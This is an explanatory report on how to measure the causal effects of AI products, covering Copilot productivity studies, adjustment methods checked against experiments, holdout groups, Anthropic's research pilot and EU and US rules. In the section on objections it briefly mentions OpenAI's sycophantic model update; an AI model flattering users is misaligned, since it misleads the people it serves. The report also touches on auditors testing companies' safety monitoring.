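Output can rise steadily with heavier AI use, like a dose effect in medicine, even if the AI has no effect. A support agent who consults the assistant once per ticket will use it 40 times in a week with 40 tickets and 60 times in a week with 60. The pattern can also reverse, because a student who opens an AI tutor only when stuck will do worst on the days of heaviest use.

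Comparing heavy users with light users adds self-selection bias. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point out in *One Click Away* that the largest effects reported for learning software often come from a small minority who chose to use it a lot. Another researcher has called this the "5 percent problem".

### Copilot use at Microsoft

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tried to avoid these problems by comparing weeks when an engineer used Copilot heavily with weeks when the same engineer used it lightly. They followed 16,223 engineers at Microsoft for 43 weeks in 2025, covering 413,732 working weeks. They measured use by counting Copilot's suggestions, the engineer's prompts and the suggestions accepted. The outcome was the number of pull requests that an engineer opened that week and completed within 28 days.

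The regression estimates each engineer's usual output and a level for each week shared by all engineers, and it adjusts for hours spent in code editors and web browsers.

| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of weeks | Pull requests compared with no use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1–41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42–164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

Coding time is a questionable control, because Copilot may change it. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are estimating efficiency, or output for a given amount of effort. They argue that the total effect is probably larger, since their estimate leaves out any time Copilot saves. They also acknowledge that this holds only if engineers don't spend the saved time on other things. Suppose Copilot cuts the coding time for an engineer's four weekly pull requests from 20 hours to 15, and the engineer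 spends the five saved hours in meetings. Fifteen hours without Copilot would have produced three pull requests, so efficiency is up by a third, but weekly output hasn't changed.

Heilman and colleagues also ran seven tests of other explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers were keener on AI in general that week | Use of Copilot in Word, Teams and similar programs instead | About +3% at most |
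| The whole team had a deadline | Teammates' pull requests as the outcome | +1–2% |
| Engineers wrote more code but reviewed less | Reviews of colleagues' code as the outcome | Reviews also rose |
| Productive spells lasted several weeks | Copilot use in the week before or after | No positive link |
| Engineers split work into smaller pieces | Only pull requests touching seven or more files | Up to +70% |
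| Engineers did easier work | Leave out changes to settings and documents only | Up to +58% |
| The result depends on how use is measured | Days of use instead of interactions | Up to +54% |

These tests make team deadlines and general enthusiasm for AI unlikely explanations. The review result shows that engineers weren't trading reviews for new code. But Copilot in a code editor has much less to do with reviewing a colleague's work than with writing one's own, so if reviews rise as well, heavy-use weeks may simply be productive weeks. Copilot also offers suggestions as people type, so writing more code produces more interactions whether or not the suggestions help. That could explain why the link is strongest for large pull requests.

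The adjustment for coding time may also be too weak. In the regression, each extra hour of coding raises expected pull requests by 2.2%, so a week with ten hours of coding should produce only about 24% more than a week with none, which seems far too little. Weeks without coding are also weeks without Copilot, because the study counts Copilot use only inside code editors. Some of the output attributed to Copilot may therefore come from having coded at all. Leaving out the weeks without coding would show how much this matters.

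The estimates average about 23% over all weeks, including those without Copilot. That is slightly above the top of the 12.9–21.8% range from the earlier randomised trial at Microsoft, which is some support for a real benefit. But the tool had changed by 2025, and the trial measured the effect of access, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Heilman and colleagues accept that only an experiment could settle the question, but they argue that a new trial isn't feasible because taking Copilot away would disrupt work and push engineers towards other tools.

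### Checking adjustment against experiments

Researchers can test adjustment by using it where an experiment has already measured the effect. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a trial of a US job-training programme for people with very poor job prospects. He kept the people who had received training but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. Before the programme, men in the trial had earned about $3,000 a year, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the surveys. In the trial, training raised men's yearly earnings by $886, but the adjusted estimates varied widely and were often large and negative.

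*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) applied modern adjustment methods to a widely used subset of these men, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794. Without adjustment, the trained men earned $8,497 less than men in one survey and $15,204 less than men in the other. With the first survey, several methods came close to the trial's estimate. With the second, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

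Imbens and Xu then dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group. The methods now gave mostly similar estimates, but with the second survey they estimated a loss, while the trial's estimate for comparable men was a gain of $306. This difference could be due to chance. Imbens and Xu also estimated the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before it began. Every method produced a large loss, so the good results with the first survey were probably partly luck.

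Online advertising is closer to AI products, because the data come from detailed logs. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook and ignored the control groups. They tried to recover each advert's effect by comparing people who saw it with eligible people who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 characteristics. The table shows the median increase that each method attributed to the adverts.

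| Outcome | Experiment | Matching on the probability of seeing the advert | Machine learning that combines regression and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

The machine-learning method removed at least half of the bias in more than half of cases, but in about one in five it did worse than no adjustment. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook runs a new auction each time to choose who sees an advert, using details that it doesn't keep.

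Adjustment worked much better in another Facebook study, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), which examined how people influence what their friends share. The unadjusted estimate was 320% too high, and adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex barely helped. Adjusting for a single measure of earlier behaviour closely related to the outcome removed 91% of the bias, and adding more than 3,700 other past behaviours raised this to over 97%.

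Choosing a better comparison can also help. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026) estimated the benefit of each hour on Khan Academy, a website for practising maths. According to On EdTech's *Interesting Reads This Week* (2026), the researchers considered a student's own hours too prone to hidden confounders, so they used changes over time in how much each teacher's classes used the site. Oreopoulos and Low found a similar gain per hour in their randomised trial of Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee schools. The similarity is encouraging, but it is an imperfect check on the earlier estimate because that study had no AI tutor. The two estimates should agree only if the tutor added little. This is plausible, because the median student messaged the tutor in 17% of exercise sessions that contained a mistake.

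Some of these lessons should carry over to AI tools. A firm that studies its own staff has better overlap than LaLonde did, and it often has years of records on the outcome it cares about. But people decide whether to use AI one task at a time, for reasons that nobody records, such as a looming deadline or an unusually easy ticket. Facebook's auctions pose a similar problem. Adjustment is more promising when an automatic router chooses between models, because a company can log all the information the router uses.

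### Placebo tests and hidden factors

The support firm can run a version of Imbens and Xu's test by estimating the assistant's "effect" on output in the quarter before the launch, adjusting for output in the quarter before that. If the users' lead was 9 tickets in both quarters, the estimate is 9 − 6.3 = 2.7, although nobody had the assistant yet. The estimate of 8.7 has the same bias, so subtracting 2.7 gives the correct 6, but only because the users' hidden advantage stayed the same.

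An analyst can also test a placebo treatment, as the GitHub study did with tools that contain no AI. In the classic example, some economists took the higher wages of workers who use computers as a sign that computers made them more productive. In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke applied the same methods to German data and found large wage differences for people who used pencils or sat down at work. Spitz-Oener writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on computers and wages then effectively stopped until she reopened the question with newer data. A failed placebo test shows that the method is unreliable, but not that the true effect is zero.

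Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to erase a result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, proposed a summary called the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both use and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero:

Robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²], where f = t ÷ √(degrees of freedom)

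Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of agents. If weekly tickets have a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the estimate of 8.7 has a standard error of about 0.5. This makes t about 17 and f about 0.55, so the robustness value is 42%. Past output explains only 16% of the variation in who uses the assistant. A hidden factor so much stronger than past output seems unlikely, so the assistant probably does help.

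The size of the effect is much less certain. A factor that explained just 16% of the remaining variation in use and output could produce the 2.7 tickets of bias. *sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett) describes software that calculates these values. The software also compares hidden factors with measured ones more rigorously than informal comparisons do, which can understate the bias. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the method to cases where whole teams get a tool together.

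A large log can make a fragile result look secure. In the Copilot study, the estimate for the heaviest use is about 31 times its standard error, but with roughly 400,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only about 5%. The figure is rough because the formula is for a different kind of regression. A low value also doesn't prove the result wrong, since weekly pull requests vary so much by chance that 5% might be a lot for one factor to explain. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that someone still has to judge how large a hidden bias could plausibly be.

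### When to act on an adjusted estimate

An adjusted estimate is good enough when no plausible bias would change the decision. Suppose the assistant costs the firm the same as 3 tickets' worth of work per user each week. The estimate of 8.7 tickets exceeds this by 5.7, about twice the bias in the placebo test, so the firm can reasonably renew its contract. If the assistant cost the same as 7 tickets, a trial would be worth the trouble, because the estimate would justify renewal but the true effect of 6 would not.

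A company that runs many experiments can use them to correct its other estimates. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on 2,226 advertising experiments to predict the effects of campaigns that had no control group. The model can use clicks and other consequences of the advert as inputs because it is trained to predict effects measured by experiments. Decisions based on its predictions differed from those based on experiments for 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for a standard industry measure.

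An AI company that has randomised hundreds of feature launches could try the same approach. But when the advertising model was trained on only 50 experiments, it explained 37% of the variation in effects, compared with 88% for the full set. It also did much worse on years missing from its training data, which is a serious problem for products that change every few months.

Adjusted estimates are least useful when the claimed effect is small, as it is in many safety claims. If a new safeguard appears to reduce harmful conversations by 5%, a slight difference between the users who received it and those who didn't could account for the whole reduction. That evidence wouldn't justify a company's decision to remove an older safeguard.

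## What developers and regulators could require

Companies that publish claims about their AI mostly decide for themselves how much evidence to offer. Regulators, customers or the companies themselves could instead set the minimum evidence required for each kind of claim. The table lists proposed minimums, with sample wording from the support desk.

| Claim | Minimum design | What to disclose | Wording it permits |
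|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive use | Random sample of conversations, plus an audit of the labels | Products, dates, exclusions, labelling errors | "In March, 30% of conversations with the assistant were about refunds" |
| Association | The same outcome measure in both groups | The above, plus how people came to be in each group and what the analysis adjusts for | "Agents who used the assistant resolved 15 more tickets a week than those who didn't" |
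| Effect on current users | Random offer or holdout group, with a record of take-up; failing that, a natural experiment that passes placebo tests | The above, plus the comparison condition, dropouts and every planned outcome | "The assistant added about 6 tickets a week for the agents who chose to use it, compared with no AI" |
| Effect of access | Random offer, with results for everyone who received it | The above, plus whether people without access found another AI | "Offering the assistant added 2.4 tickets a week per agent" |
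| Effect on a firm or population | Random assignment of whole teams, firms or areas that represent the target | The above, plus who is missing from the sample, spillovers and added costs such as review time | "The desk as a whole resolved more tickets because its teams had the assistant" |

An adjusted comparison belongs in the association row, however many factors the analyst adjusts for, unless the company has checked the method against its own experiments. This standard applies to what the company tells other people, and the company may still reasonably act on such an estimate itself.

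Under this standard, Anthropic could write that Claude *estimates* an 80% saving in time, because that describes a set of labels. It would need a trial that timed the whole job to write that "Claude cuts task time by 80%", because that is a claim about users. Similarly, OpenAI could report that a new model gave 65–80% fewer responses that broke the company's guidelines, but not that the model reduced harm.

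### Holdout groups at major releases

The most demanding requirement would be for developers to keep a random share of users on the old model for a few months after each major release. Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose which model to use for each task, and it separates the new model's effect from everything else that changed around the release. It can't show the effect of using AI compared with not using it, since both groups have a chatbot.

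The main burden falls on the people in the holdout group. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and its new model saves each of them 5 minutes a week more than the old one. Keeping 1% of users on the old model for 12 weeks would mean that a million people each lose an hour. A group that large would be wasteful if the aim were only to measure time savings, because a holdout group of 10,000 is enough to detect a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations.

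Detecting rare harms requires holding back more people. If one user in 10,000 has a serious crisis during the 12 weeks on the old model, a group of 10,000 will have about one case, and a group of a million will have about 100. That is enough to detect an increase in risk of about a third, provided the developer can find out about crises in both groups.

The developer also has to keep the old model running. Many developers already do this for business customers, who often stay on one version so that an update doesn't break their software. Those customers can't easily join a holdout group, so the results would mostly describe consumers. A milder requirement is to randomise which model is the default and let people switch. This inconveniences users very little, but it needs a larger group because some of them will switch.

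### Plans, denominators and assignment logs

Registering a plan takes an analyst a few days. It removes the bias from choosing outcomes, dates and subgroups after seeing the results, but only if the registry lists every trial. Suppose a company tests many features that each save users 2% of their time, and each trial has a standard error of 2 percentage points. About one trial in six will show a statistically significant saving, and the average saving in those trials will be 5%. If the company publishes only those trials, it will overstate the average saving by a factor of two and a half, even if every trial was run correctly.

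Publishing denominators and exclusions takes even less work, because the company already has the numbers. Outsiders can use them to reweight the results, or to notice that a harm rate fell because millions of students joined. Publishing them doesn't remove any bias by itself, and the company gives up some secrecy about how many people use each product.

An assignment log records which model and safeguards handled each request, and how likely the router was to choose another model. Analysts can use it to correct for a router that sends hard queries to the strongest model. At 200 bytes per record, a service handling a billion requests a day would store about 73 terabytes a year, a small expense for a company of that size. The company has to keep these records for at least as long as the period its claims cover. Preferably, it would also keep its retired models usable so that researchers can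 rerun old prompts.

### Audits and outside outcomes

Audit samples remove the bias from labelling errors and mainly require reviewers' time. Checking 2,000 sessions before a release and 2,000 after it, at 20 minutes each, takes about 1,300 hours, which costs about $80,000 at $60 an hour. A large developer could easily afford this, but it would also need users' permission for people to read those sessions.

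Outcomes from outside the product, such as reopened tickets, exam marks or survey answers, show what happens after a session, which usage logs don't record. Collecting them is expensive mostly because people drop out. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on wellbeing, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each group at the end. If only 40% finish, roughly the share in the four-week ChatGPT trial, it has to recruit about 7,800 people across both groups. The company should ask for consent before it assigns anyone to a group. If it asks afterwards, people who like the new model may be more willing to agree, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

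For productivity and other benefits, it seems sensible to apply these requirements only to companies that publish a causal claim. A company could then sell a chatbot without having to prove that the chatbot saves time. The same rule would work badly for safety, because a company could avoid the expense by never looking for harm. Regulators would do better to require large developers to measure a few specified harms, whether or not the developers discuss those harms publicly.

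### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

The company analysing the data profits from a favourable answer, and independent replication is the only one of these requirements that addresses this bias. Anka Reuel, a co-lead of the AI Observatory, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what companies report about usage.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot is the most substantial attempt so far to provide one. In February, it began working with a Stanford language technology lab, an Oxford human cognition lab, and METR. It already had relationships with all three. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped turn them into a form that its analysis tool could run. The teams tested the questions on public conversations, then Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff reviewed them. Claude answered the final versions for about 250,000 conversations per team, from April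 and May. Anthropic paid for these runs.

The outside researchers saw only categories and counts, not conversations, and Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing the results. The staff removed or redacted clusters covering 4.3% of conversations for Stanford, 3.9% for Oxford and 3.0% for METR. These figures exclude the Oxford question that Anthropic withdrew entirely. Anthropic shared most of what the tool found about misuse, but withheld descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason for each removal, which is more than most published usage studies offer.

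The contracts limited Anthropic's right of review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information, and research accuracy. The researchers were free to publish findings Anthropic disliked. Accuracy is the vaguest of the four grounds, and a company could use it to object to a conclusion it dislikes. Anthropic reports that it asked only for corrections to descriptions of its method. A later programme could give this right to an outside referee.

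Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data before release. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more credits. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

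A higher minimum cluster size will protect privacy but make rare behaviour harder to study. If the minimum rose from 500 conversations to 2,500 in a sample of 250,000, the smallest visible cluster would grow from 0.2% of conversations to 1%. Under either minimum, researchers would miss a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations unless they had defined a fixed category for it in advance.

The early findings are mostly descriptions and associations. The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted. The Oxford team found that people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. Warmth may cheer people up, or cheerful people may draw warmer replies. Claude also labeled both sides of the conversation from the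 same transcript, so some of the link could come from the labeling. Of the three teams, only METR tried to measure an effect, by comparing data from before and after a model release.

The pilot excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it can't support claims about AI in firms. The researchers also couldn't follow users over time, so they couldn't check whether users learned, quit or moved to another product. Anthropic calls the process slow by an AI laboratory's standards and demanding to run, and hasn't decided how far it can expand the process. When Anthropic announced the results in August, two of the three teams were still writing theirs up. The conversations took place before Claude Fable 5 was released in June.

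A fairly small change would make such a programme much more useful for causal questions. Anthropic's tool can already attach facts computed without Claude, such as the number of messages in a conversation. A company could attach each account's randomly assigned group in the same way, total the outcomes for each person, and release averages for the two groups. Outsiders could then check a holdout result without reading any conversations.

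### What is law and what is only proposed

No law discussed here requires a developer to keep a holdout group. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Does it ask for causal evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: monitoring of high-risk AI after sale | Law, though the standards that monitoring must check apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act: reports of serious incidents | Law, with the same uncertainty for high-risk AI | Only about a likely causal link in a single case |
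| EU Digital Services Act: data access for researchers | In force for the largest platforms and search engines | No, but researchers can request the results of companies' experiments |
| US reports of harm from medical devices | In force | Only whether a device may have contributed to a single case |
| US orders to study a medical device after sale | In force, at the regulator's discretion | Sometimes |
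| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| Holdout groups, registered plans and the other requirements above | Proposals | Yes |

#### The EU AI Act

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's standards. This category includes AI for hiring, education and access to essential services. A tool that rated the performance of the support desk's agents would be high-risk, but one that drafted their replies normally would not. Article 72 concerns compliance, so a provider can satisfy it by tracking error rates without a comparison group.

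Article 73 addresses causation more directly. It requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its AI and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. An investigator can often establish such a link in a single case, such as when a patient followed a wrong medical instruction. This is much harder for harms that also happen without AI. If a chatbot raises the number of crises among its users from 100 to 130, nobody can identify which 30 it caused, and only a comparison between groups would reveal the increase.

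A July 2026 amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed the main rules for high-risk AI, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Most of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is part of a regulated product, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, nevertheless lists the monitoring and incident duties as having applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. It isn't clear what a provider should monitor in the meantime, since the standards don't yet apply.

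The original Act required the European Commission to write a standard template for monitoring plans. According to a Council of the EU document, the November 2025 Omnibus proposal offered companies "more flexibility" by dropping the harmonised plan. The adopted version instead requires the Commission to publish guidance on the plans by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to recommend comparison groups and audit samples, though companies would be free to ignore it.

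The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI built on a company's own general-purpose model, including most well-known chatbots. A marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) sets out the new powers. The Office can order a company to keep any data needed to assess compliance, can appoint outside auditors, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It could presumably order a company to keep its assignment logs if they were relevant to a legal duty. But it may use the data it collects only to enforce the Act, so it couldn't give the logs to economists testing a claim about productivity.

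#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a stronger right to data. Under Article 40, they can apply to a national regulator for non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, and their research must concern systemic risks, such as serious harm to mental health, or the measures companies take against those risks. The Commission's detailed rules, which have applied since October 2025, mention A/B test results as data that researchers might request.

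This may be the most useful of the European provisions, because large companies run thousands of experiments that they never publish. But it covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine, and a study of whether AI saves time would probably not count as research on systemic risk. The Act also gives researchers access only to what already exists, so they can't use it to make a company run a new trial.

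#### US medical devices

In the US, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, usually within 30 days. Regulators can use these reports to spot possible problems but not to measure how often they occur, because the reports don't include the number of people who used the device and have no comparison group.

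Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order the maker of certain moderate- and high-risk medical devices to study a specific safety question once the device is on sale, generally for up to three years. The maker proposes a design, and the FDA decides whether that design can answer the question. Depending on the question, the study might be a review of complaints, a comparison of patient groups or a randomised trial.

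This is a good model for AI because the regulator starts from a question and then chooses the evidence. A regulator worried about emotional dependence, for example, could order a trial from the few companies with enough users to run one. These rules usually don't cover general-purpose chatbots currently, because US law defines a device by its intended medical use.

### Would the White House accord's auditors check such claims?

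Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors under an accord signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports.

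This remit excludes claims about productivity, learning or wellbeing. It partly covers claims about safety, because an auditor could plant test cases and count how many a company's monitoring catches. But a control can work as intended without reducing harm. For example, an auditor could have confirmed that the support firm's warning about medical details appeared every time, but would have had no reason to look for the cases that agents had moved to chatbots on their phones.

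The companies have until 31 December to hire an auditor and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

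The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. The gap is real, though Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules. The January standards could narrow it by requiring auditors to state which public safety claims they examined and which they didn't.

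### Objections to mandated experiments

Privacy is a weaker objection to holdout groups than to most research on logs. A company can compare two groups of 10,000 people and publish two averages, which reveal far less than thousands of detailed clusters do. The privacy risk grows when researchers link usage to health records or follow people for a year. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy safeguards before supporting research that tracks users over time. For linked or long-term studies, companies should ask for consent, keep the data on their own servers, and have outside researchers send in their analysis code. It is acceptable that some questions will remain unanswered because too few people consent.

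Companies can also fairly object that registering a plan would reveal upcoming launches to rivals. A registry could keep the plan sealed until it publishes the results. The company could show more sensitive details, such as how a router chooses between models, only to an auditor. The Digital Services Act already has a procedure for this kind of dispute, under which a platform may object that a request endangers its trade secrets but must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

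The ethical objection is more serious. A holdout group doesn't get a model that the company believes is better, and if the withheld feature protects people, some could be hurt. For ordinary features, companies already withhold changes from some users whenever they release a product in stages or run an A/B test. They also often don't know whether an update helps. OpenAI believed that its sycophantic update was an improvement, and a holdout group might have shown otherwise if the company had measured the right outcomes.

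No regulator should require a company to withhold a suicide safeguard that experts already have good reason to trust. The company could instead compare two trusted versions of the safeguard, or accept weaker evidence and state that it is weaker when making its claim. Every mandated trial should have an outside ethics review and a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

If a trial takes 12 weeks and a new model is released every eight, the results will describe a model that has already been replaced. Developers could partly solve this by running a short trial at each release, comparing the new model with the previous one, and adding up the results. If model B saves 2 minutes a task compared with A, and C saves 3 compared with B, then C saves about 5 compared with A, provided people bring similar tasks throughout. The errors also accumulate, so after four releases the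 standard error of the total is twice that of a single trial.

Adding up the results of short trials would miss effects that develop slowly, such as lost skills or growing dependence. To study those, a company could encourage some randomly chosen people to use AI more for a year and others to use it less, with everyone using whichever model is current. This would measure the effect of using a changing product for a year, as users do.

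Small firms have the best case for an exemption, because their trials would be expensive and often uninformative. A company that randomly assigned half of its 2,000 users to a treatment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.125 standard deviations or more. Twenty such companies that pooled identical trials could detect effects of about 0.03. The EU already allows simpler technical documentation for firms with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million, as FPF explains. A similar threshold for experiments should preferably count users as well as staff, so that a small firm whose chatbot has 20 million users does not qualify. Exempt firms would have only the cheap duties of disclosing their data and exclusions and claiming no more than their evidence supports.
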